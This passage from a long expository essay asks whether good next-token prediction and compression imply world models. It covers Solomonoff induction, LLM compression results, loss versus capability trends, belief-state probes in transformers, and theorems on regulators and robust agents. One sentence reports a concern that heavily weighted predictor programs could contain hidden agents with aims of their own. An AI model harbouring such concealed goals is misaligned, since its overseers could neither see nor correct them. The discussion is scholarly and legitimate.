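The case for a deeper connection starts with a principle from statistics, minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. According to this principle, the best hypothesis about some data is the one that minimises

length of the hypothesis + length of the data when encoded with its help.

Suppose the weather diary with the barometer runs for 1,000 days and stating a probability takes 10 bits. Each day has two one-bit entries, one for the needle and one for the storm, so copying out the diary takes 2,000 bits.

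| Hypothesis | Hypothesis | Diary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Falls and storms each have a fixed frequency and are unrelated | 20 bits | 1,763 bits | 1,783 bits |
| Storms are more frequent when the needle falls | 30 bits | 1,201 bits | 1,231 bits |

Stating the connection between needle and storm takes 10 bits and saves 562. A "hypothesis" that listed every entry would reduce the bits needed to encode the diary to zero, but it would itself take 2,000 bits. The principle therefore favours real patterns over memorised answers.

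Brevity, if anything, favours the wrong causal model here. The pressure model and the needle model encode the diary equally well, and each needs three probabilities (1/3, 0.9 and 0.9 for the pressure model; 0.3, 0.9 and 3/70 for the needle model), but the needle model, which is wrong, has one variable fewer. More varied data might reverse this, for example a diary that also covered days when someone had tampered with the barometer.

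In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every hypothesis that a computer can express. Solomonoff induction considers all programs that output probabilities for what comes next. A program L bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The method's forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts, so it gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that any single program of length L gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that program's by at most L bits, however long the sequence. If a million-bit program can give the true probabilities for a text, then over a trillion tokens Solomonoff's method loses on average at most a millionth of a bit more per token than a forecaster who knew those probabilities from the start.

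This result is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that accurate prediction requires capturing the process behind the data. But the guarantee covers only the predictions. A heavily weighted program may still have the wrong causal structure, and some theorists worry that such programs could contain agents with aims of their own.

There is also the practical objection that no computer can carry out the method. Even finding the shortest program that prints a given text is impossible in general. Suppose some program could always find the length of that shortest program. Then a slightly longer program could go through all possible texts in order and print the first one that no program shorter than a million bits can print. But this searching program might be only ten thousand bits long, so it would have printed a text that no program of its length can print.

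The usual reply is that approximations are good enough. The combined length of a compressed file and the program that restores it is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. Better compressors lower that limit, so we can measure progress without reaching the ideal. This is a fair defence of compression research, but it weakens the inference from compression to understanding, because nobody can tell how far a trained network is from the shortest description, and a network that comes close in length may still work quite differently from it.

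### Hutter's prize and Sutskever's claim

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who developed a theory of ideal agents from Solomonoff's work, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. The reasoning is that compressing an encyclopaedia well takes intelligence, and that file size is easy to measure. Since 2020, entrants have had to compress a billion bytes. The rules count the size of the program that restores the text as well as the compressed file, since otherwise an entrant could store the text in the program.

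Hutter's own definition of intelligence, written with Shane Legg, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in He, 2026, *tufazip*). This requires more than compression, because a compressor doesn't need to achieve anything in an environment, although an agent could use one to predict the results of its actions.

Sutskever's claim is about what the compressor has to learn. In his view text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well enough must learn the process that produced it. He illustrated this in 2023 with a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word, a network would have to have followed the plot, the clues and the characters' motives. (The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that predicting a text can be harder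 than writing it.)

The example is persuasive about perfect prediction, but the argument depends on how accurate "well enough" has to be. If a network can't distinguish between five equally plausible suspects, it gives the right name a probability of 1/5 and incurs a loss of about 2.3 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per token over a novel of 100,000 tokens. It may also reduce that loss without following the plot, because the culprit in a detective novel is seldom the first person the police arrest. Sutskever therefore seems to be right that solving the crime improves prediction, and that a predictor with the lowest achievable loss would have to do whatever the best solution requires, but a very good score doesn't show that a network has solved the crime.

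### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can pass any hour-long test of conversation just by searching this list.

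We can turn Block's machine into a predictor by storing a list of probabilities for the next token after every possible stretch of text. If the entries were right, this table would achieve the lowest possible log loss without having a world model of any grade.

Nobody could build such a table, because it would need too many entries. Suppose the best possible predictor of some kind of text has a log loss of 2 bits per token. There are then in effect four plausible tokens at each step, and about 4ⁿ plausible texts of n tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens is only two or three pages long, but there are roughly 10⁶⁰² plausible texts of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could only cover texts of about 133 tokens. Physicists think a region of that size can hold roughly 10¹²² bits. Even if the table used all of them, with one bit per entry,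 it would only reach about 200 tokens.

The training data would run out much sooner. Ten trillion tokens contain at most ten trillion different 40-token passages, which is about one in a hundred billion of the plausible ones. A network that predicts new text well must therefore do more than retrieve stored passages, although it may well have memorised famous speeches and standard legal wording.

Block knew that his machine was physically impossible, but this did not affect his argument that intelligent behaviour is not the same thing as intelligence. That conceptual point stands, but we can rule out a lookup table for an actual network, so good prediction of new text is evidence that the network has compressed its data in some way.

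The counting argument rules out pure memorisation, but the network could still rely on a large collection of heuristics. A network with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which is enough room for 1.4 billion rules of 100 bytes each. Such rules can apply to text outside the training data, as "after 'the professor said that', expect 'he'" does, and several can combine to predict one token. A single model of the underlying process might be shorter than the rules it replaces, but the network's description only has to fit in its weights, not be as short as possible.

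### Counting the network's own size

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how well language models compress data. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that this method compressed English Wikipedia text, in pieces of 2,048 bytes, to about a twelfth of its size. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it also compressed photographs and speech more than formats designed for images and audio did. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, against 58.5 per cent for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for FLAC.

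Chinchilla's ability to compress photographs may reflect a general skill at finding patterns in whatever sequence it receives, rather than knowledge of the visual world. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and a predictor that picks this up from the first few hundred bytes can compress the rest without representing any of the objects in the picture.

These rates exclude the size of the network. The Wikipedia file was one gigabyte, while Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. Sending both the compressed text and the network would take about 140 times as much data as sending the original file.

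Greene ran a similar comparison in 2026 with the openly downloadable Qwen3 models. He used news articles from 2026, a papal encyclical from May 2026 and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The models came out about a year before the news and the encyclical, so they could not have memorised either. The figures below are in bits per byte, where uncompressed text takes 8.

| Compressor | News | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
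|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The larger network compresses every text better, but it needs about three times as many bits for Joyce's invented language as for the news. When Greene includes the weights in the compressed size, the smallest network needs 4,801 bits per byte for his one megabyte of news. He calculates that it would have to compress about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text before it beat zstd, a more modern relative of gzip.

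A measure of how well a network compresses text should probably include the size of its weights, counted against all the text the network is used to predict. If we leave out the weights, a program that contains the text can "compress" it to nothing, so the measure no longer guards against memorising. But a developer can use the same weights for any number of texts, so it seems unfair to count them all against one. The training data for a large model runs to many terabytes. On that scale 14 billion weights are a small addition, and the network still compresses the data when we include them.

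Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with its network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical and can handle the next batch. The total length is the sum of the losses during training, plus the length of a short program. He used a variant of this method to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, counting the decoder and a small set of starting weights. That result ranked second on a long-running compression benchmark in September 2026.

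Prequential coding gives much shorter codes to networks that learn efficiently, which bears on an objection from the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a system can have great skill and little intelligence if it needed vast experience to get there. By this standard, a low loss after trillions of tokens is little evidence of intelligence. Prequential code length also depends on how quickly the loss fell. Suppose two networks each process a billion tokens and both end at 2 bits per token. If the first stays at 10 bits per token for 10 million tokens before it improves, and the second stays there for 500 million, their prequential codes are 2.08 billion and 6 billion bits long.

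This answers only part of Chollet's objection. The figures that AI companies publish are for finished networks and don't account for the learning that produced them. Quickly learning to predict more web text also differs from picking up an unfamiliar game after a few examples, which is closer to what Chollet has in mind.

### Loss and ability

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared about thirty publicly available models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed recent text from the matching field. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits a model needed per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

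That is a strong relationship for models from so many developers, but it covers a fairly narrow range of losses, and most smooth curves look straight over a short stretch. The correlation also doesn't show how the models reach their answers, since a better collection of heuristics would improve both compression and test scores.

Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between pretraining loss and capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's published figures as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*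 (2026) reports Kaplan's more general claim that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

Loss still matters a good deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from the loss of the pretrained network and the release date of the finished model. Together these accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

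Compression may have contributed even to the half of recent progress that seems unrelated to it. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. If so, some of what o3 gained over GPT-4o may already have been in the pretrained network. We can't determine how much from the loss figures, because they measure how well the network predicts text, not what later training can get out of it.

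The most recent data show the opposite puzzle, with loss falling much faster but no matching change of pace in the main capability indexes. Cotra and Denain, who analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation organisation METR, put the fall in loss at 0.022 nats per token a year (about 0.03 bits) until February 2026 and 0.156 nats a year (about 0.23 bits) after that. Perplexity on OpenAI's code was therefore falling by about 2 per cent a year, and now falls by about 14 per cent. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise scores while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have relied on different mixtures of lower loss and better use of output at different times.

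Others doubt that the break in the trend means much. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which he thinks unlikely, and notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small. None of these explanations eliminates the link between loss and ability, but they make it hard to infer any particular ability from a loss figure, let alone a particular internal structure.

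### What a goal is worth in bits

Knowing a writer's goals could save a predictor many bits in total while barely lowering its average loss. Suppose a predictor has a log loss of 2.000 bits per token, and knowing what the writer is trying to achieve would save 1 bit on one token in 1,000. The loss would fall only to 1.999, but over a trillion training tokens the saving would be a billion bits.

Suppose the network needs 10 million weights, at 16 bits each, to represent writers' goals and work out what follows from them. Those weights take up 160 million bits and save a billion, about six times as many, so they are worth including by the standard of minimum description length. Ordinary training doesn't apply this standard directly, because it lowers the loss by adjusting a fixed number of weights and doesn't try to shorten the network's description. But the weights have many competing uses,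 and saving a billion bits is a good use of 10 million weights. Training therefore favors modeling goals, if it can find a way to do so.

The incentive to model goals shrinks if heuristics already capture most of the saving. Suppose that a few simple rules, such as that politicians defend their records and advertisements end by asking for money, capture nine-tenths of it. A model of goals would then save only another 100 million bits, which is less than the number needed to store its weights. Whether such a model improves compression overall therefore depends on how often people do things that their goals explain but their habits don't.

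We could learn almost nothing from the average loss about which of these had happened. At the recent pace, OpenAI's models improve by 0.001 bits per token on the company's code in less than two days, and a network could gain that much from better guesses about punctuation. It would be more informative to measure the loss only on tokens where the writer's goal matters, because there the network saves a full bit by doubling the probability it gives the right token. The test should also include passages in which goals and habits lead to different words, such as a scene where a habitual liar has good reason to tell the truth.

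## What an optimal predictor must keep track of

Solomonoff's guarantee covers a method's predictions but not what happens inside a predictor. Computational mechanics partly fills this gap by identifying which differences between past sequences of data a predictor must preserve to reach the lowest achievable log loss. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces the field to research on chaos in turbulent fluids. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced its central idea in 1989, and later researchers developed it into theorems. These theorems support the claim that accurate prediction requires capturing the process behind the data, but only for perfect predictors and only to the extent that the process is visible in the data.

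### Causal states

Many differences between pasts have no effect on the future. A fair coin has the same chances on its next toss after ten heads as after ten tails. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. A fair coin has one causal state. A traffic light that repeats green, amber and red has three, because only its current colour matters for predicting what follows.

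They prove that an optimal predictor has to tell causal states apart. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a predictor remembers is a summary of the past. No summary allows better predictions than the complete past, because summarising can only discard information.
2. The causal state is a summary that discards nothing useful. All the pasts in a causal state imply the same probabilities, so someone who knows only the causal state can predict as well as someone who knows the complete past.
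3. Suppose a predictor's memory is the same after two pasts from different causal states. It must then make the same forecast after both, although the right forecasts differ. If rain has a probability of 0.9 after one past and 0.1 after the other, and the two are equally common, the best single forecast is 0.5. That costs 1 bit per day, whereas using the right forecast each time costs 0.47.
4. An optimal predictor therefore never merges pasts from different causal states, apart from pasts that have probability zero. Anyone who could read its memory could work out the causal state.

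Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state is the least an optimal predictor can remember, though it may remember more. They also prove that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so an observer who knows the current state can update it with each new symbol without remembering earlier ones. To do this, the observer needs a state representation and something like a transition model, though one without actions.

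### The even process

A standard example is the even process, a hidden Markov model with two states. A hidden Markov model moves at random among states that an observer can't see and emits symbols that the observer can see. In state A, the even process emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The number of 1s between any two 0s is therefore even, as in 0110111100.

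An observer who knows these rules can keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. The process spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, so the observer starts with those probabilities. To update them, the observer multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state emits the observed symbol, assigns the result to the state that follows, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the first symbol is 1, the process moved either from A to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or from B to A, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. These are equal, so the new belief is 1/2 for each state.

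| Symbols so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11011 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first 0 removes all doubt, because only A emits 0 and the process then stays in A. After that the observer only has to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Two states of memory are enough from then on. (*Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) gives the process four causal states, because it includes the two uncertain beliefs that an observer alternates between before the first 0.)

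A predictor that sees only the last 20 symbols can't always do this. If they include a 0, it can count the 1s since the most recent 0. If all 20 are 1s, the right probability of another 1 is either 1/2 or 1, and its best estimate is 2/3. A longer window doesn't solve the problem, since a run of 1s can be longer than any window.

This failure barely raises the average loss, though. The last 20 symbols are all 1s only about once in a thousand times, and the predictor's loss is then 0.25 bits higher on average, so its overall log loss is about 0.00025 bits per symbol above the minimum of 0.667. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2017) shows that this excess shrinks exponentially as the window grows but never reaches zero. A table covering every 20-symbol window that the process can produce would have 28,656 entries, compared with two states. Tracking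 the state therefore takes far less memory, but the two methods would be hard to tell apart by their loss alone.

### The fractal experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks that learn to predict such processes contain belief states. Their main example was Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. The symbols give only partial information about the hidden state, so an observer never becomes certain of it. We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences of symbols form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts that researchers should find this fractal inside a trained network.

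The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a sequence. They fitted a linear probe, a formula to convert the 64 activations at the final layer into the three probabilities that make up the correct belief. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted.

A formula that combines 64 numbers might produce an interesting shape from almost anything, so the controls are important. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's loss fell. A formula fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with the wrong belief, the best formula put every point near the centre of the triangle.

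The Mess3 result has a weakness that these controls don't address. In this process, a linear formula converts beliefs into next-symbol probabilities and back, so a network that represented only those probabilities would pass the same test. We already knew the network had to compute them.

The second process in the paper is therefore better evidence. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. The distances between the true beliefs explained most of the variation in those measurements (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-symbol probabilities explained much less (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that made no difference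 to its prediction of the next symbol.

Training on the next symbol can have this effect because a language model has to predict the next symbol at every position. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a forecaster who needs only the next few symbols can merge causal states that differ later on, but a language model will have to predict those later symbols too. For example, although the first random bit doesn't help predict the second, a predictor that discards it can't predict the third. For a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from symbol to symbol, optimal next-symbol prediction provably requires keeping everything relevant to the whole future. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it could ignore a detail now and retrieve it later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implications for transformers are much less obvious.

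The network also did not have to store beliefs in such a readable form, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process without representing them linearly. In the trained network, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together. The paper reported no interventions on these representations, so it did not show whether the network used them to make its predictions.

### Larger models and more natural text

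In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did intervene, using ordinary language models. They gave six openly downloadable models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models had to work out each process from the sequence itself. Probes recovered the belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different belief, the predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

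These results are strong evidence that belief states also occur in networks that aren't tiny, but they are weaker than the R² values suggest. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that the paper features most, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Probes also did surprisingly well on control sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Some of the high fit must therefore arise because recent letters are easy to read from the activations. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could explain, but it is unclear whether that extra information affects later predictions.

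Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The active direction usually stayed the same, but about once in 20 tokens it moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million weights on these documents alone. A probe on this network identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the nudging worked. (Guessing would give 12.5 per cent.)

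The R² for the full belief state was 0.49. A second network, trained on documents in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from recognising each direction's effect on the recent text, and only a small part from having learned how the hidden variable moves. This result is weaker than those on artificial sequences, as one might expect when the variable is only one faint influence on the text.

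### How approximate predictors economise

A real language model isn't optimal, and a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than its network has room for, so it must keep some kind of approximation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes one way networks use fewer dimensions. The researchers combined the outputs of five small processes into a single token at each step, with nothing in the data to mark the five parts. A belief about every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or 10 in all, and lose no information as long as the processes are independent. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations.

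The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Separate beliefs about each process were no longer enough for optimal prediction, because an observer who can't tell which tokens are noise has to consider the processes together. The networks still used about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later only if there was enough noise. So an imperfect predictor may treat things as independent when they aren't, because this takes fewer dimensions and is nearly right.

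More training doesn't necessarily bring a network to the exact belief state. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the original experiment. Their predictions and representations of the belief state improved together. In a single run that was ten times longer still, the error in the represented beliefs started to rise and then seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size can't express these beliefs exactly, so it may settle on an approximation.

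A network's design also affects what it represents. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) trained networks to predict a walker that moves one square at a time on a grid and must reach a given square after exactly 20 moves. An optimal predictor needs only the walker's position and the number of moves so far. In one version, obstacles leave the walker with the same two options, up or down, on three different squares, but its later prospects differ from square to square.

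The transformers represented the position even where it made no difference to the next move. Their first layer represented each move as a direction and averaged the moves so far, which gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. Later layers turned this average into probabilities for the next move. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. Probes could read the position from these networks too, but it was mixed with other information and never appeared as a separate stage. Equally accurate predictors can therefore organise the same information quite differently, and a separate representation of position is partly a result of the network's architecture.

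### What the theorem doesn't cover

The word "causal" in "causal state" is misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use it in an extremely weak sense taken from David Hume, where a cause is something that its effect regularly follows. They replace "regularly" with probabilities. The pressure model and the needle model of the barometer therefore have the same causal states, and even an optimal predictor of the weather diary needn't contain a causal model.

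An optimal predictor also doesn't need to track features of the process that don't affect the data. Suppose state A of the even process were really two states that behaved identically. No sequence could reveal this, so a predictor would gain nothing by representing it. Infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given process, and an optimal predictor must capture only what they have in common, which is how the observable future depends on the past.

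### How far a predictor must track goals

In one version of the grid experiment, the walker's destination is equally likely to be four squares west or four squares east of its starting point. Suppose it is two squares east of the start after six moves. With 14 moves left, there are 3003² routes to the eastern destination and 1001² to the western one, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it is going east. An optimal predictor's forecasts have to reflect those odds, and in that sense it must track where the walker is going. But the odds follow from the walker's position and the number of moves left, so a network that represents those two things can predict optimally without a separate variable for the destination.

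*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies processes with several interacting agents, each a simple automaton that takes in symbols, changes its internal state and emits symbols to the others. Small transformers that learned to predict two such agents had a separate belief state for each. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions changed almost exactly as they should. With five agents, separate beliefs take 40 numbers and a joint belief takes 59,048. The networks stayed close to the smaller, separate representation.

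A language model might represent the characters in a story separately for the same reason. However, the separation became less efficient when the researchers left one agent's actions out of the data. In one such experiment, the optimal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the observer had to consider the agents' states in combination. Ordinary text also leaves out most of what people do. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other, even if nothing in it has a goal. Separate belief states are therefore weak evidence that a network represents goals.

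If an agent has a goal, the theorem requires an optimal predictor to track that goal only to the extent that it changes the observed future. For example, two nephews might write equally warm letters to a rich aunt, one out of affection and the other for her money. If their letters would stay alike whatever happened, a predictor of the letters could ignore the difference in motive. But if the aunt might lose her fortune, and only the affectionate nephew would then keep writing, an optimal predictor must use any early clue to their motives when she loses it, even if the clue has no bearing on the next hundred words. If the letters contain no clue, the predictor can do no better than assign each motive its probability.

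## What a competent agent must know about its environment

Other theorems start from an agent that reliably achieves its goals, instead of one that predicts accurately, and show what the agent must know about its environment. Some go further than the results about causal states, showing that the agent must have a transition model or even a causal model. They also need stronger assumptions, and applying them to a system that only predicts takes some care.

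### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that successfully controls a complex system has to model it, and that this includes the brain. In their setup, a regulator responds to a system, and the two together determine an outcome. For example, a heater responds to the weather, and the two together determine a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is the lowest log loss achievable in predicting it, so the best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable.

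Suppose that on cold days the heater sometimes runs on high, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes on low, which gives 15. Giving whichever temperature is already more common even more often would make the outcome more predictable, so this heater isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to the same weather only if the different responses lead to the same outcome, and then a single response would work just as well. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call it a model only in this sense.

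The theorem is much weaker than the slogan. It doesn't cover every good regulator, since one that chooses randomly between two equally good responses is just as successful. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. The fixed response also doesn't have to vary with the system. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year, a heater that is always off is an optimal regulator, so by this definition it is a model of the weather. A heater that reliably holds a nursery at 45 degrees is a good regulator too, because entropy measures only predictability. One reader, in *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the result "correct but trivial".

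*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem by adding a bottleneck. The regulator receives information, must compress it into a limited memory, and only then finds out which task it faces. For example, a navigator might study a set of charts and have to return them before the captain names a destination. If every difference in the coastline would change the best route to some possible destination, her notes must preserve everything the charts revealed about the coast. If the notes also contain nothing superfluous, they are equivalent to a probability distribution over possible coastlines, given the charts.

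This is a much better reason to expect a model, and it closely resembles the argument that an optimal predictor can't merge causal states. It has the same limits, since it applies only to optimal regulators and concerns what information the notes contain, not how the navigator writes them down.

### Agents that cope with changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem about causal models. It concerns an agent that observes some variables in its environment and makes one decision, with a score that depends on both the decision and the environment. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter for the score. Weather forecasting meets this condition, since a forecast of rain doesn't make it rain.

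People then intervene on the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting its values, or choosing at random among several such changes. The agent is told which intervention applies but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under all these interventions, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for almost all tasks where the best decision depends on the environment. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links.

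The proof works by mixing two interventions and finding the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. In the barometer example, suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing, without seeing the needle, whether there will be a storm. With probability q someone forces the needle down, and otherwise someone forces a storm, which is possible in the mathematics though not in practice. If p is the chance of a storm after forcing the needle down, the overall chance of a storm is qp + (1 − q).

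In the pressure model p is 0.3, so the best guess changes from "storm" to "no storm" when q passes 5/7. An observer who sees the agent switch there can solve 5/7 × p + 2/7 = 1/2 and recover p = 0.3. An agent that relied on the needle model, where p is 0.9, would guess "storm" at every q. When q is 1 it would be right only 30 per cent of the time instead of 70, so an agent with low regret cannot be relying on that model. The full proof repeats this step, starting with the direct causes of the score and working back through their causes.

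The weather diary could not reveal p, however long it was. The theorem derives p by assuming that the agent already copes with interventions, which is a very demanding assumption when it covers every variable. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn to cope with interventions if its training data don't determine the causal model.

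*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that Richens and Everitt's agents are told what has changed, whereas real agents have to discover it through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply persuasively that coping without being told is harder, so an agent that manages it must know at least as much.

### Reading a transition model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in an environment with finitely many states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not quickly. When it takes action a in state s, state s′ follows with a probability P that doesn't change over time. The full set of these probabilities is a transition model.

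A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and in the next step turn on the dishwasher", or a choice among several sequences, any of which will do. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. A bounded goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. It has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ, and for every goal of depth n or less it satisfies

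chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance of success.

If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. The definition requires only competence, regardless of how the agent works.

To recover P, an observer gives the agent goals that force it to choose. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks. Its goal is to do either of two things:

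- flash a green light, then push the door 25 times and get through at most k times;
- flash a red light, then push the door 25 times and get through more than k times.

The robot must choose a light before it touches the door, so its first action shows which result it treats as more likely. If the door opens half the time, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
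|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | red |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |

The observer raises k until the robot switches from red to green, then divides that k by 25 to estimate P. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt has two subgoals, reaching the door to push it and getting the specified result. Flashing the light adds one more, so the goal has depth 2 × 25 + 1 = 51. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. The estimate from the robot in the table is much closer than that. A failure rate of 0.1 doesn't allow the robot to choose green at 11 or red at 13, so it must switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of either 0.48 or 0.52. The bound is looser because it holds for every P, n and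 δ.

Even a poor agent reveals a lot about its environment if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound is still 0.11 at depth 451. For rare events, though, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If the door opens one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so a competent agent might treat the door as permanently stuck.

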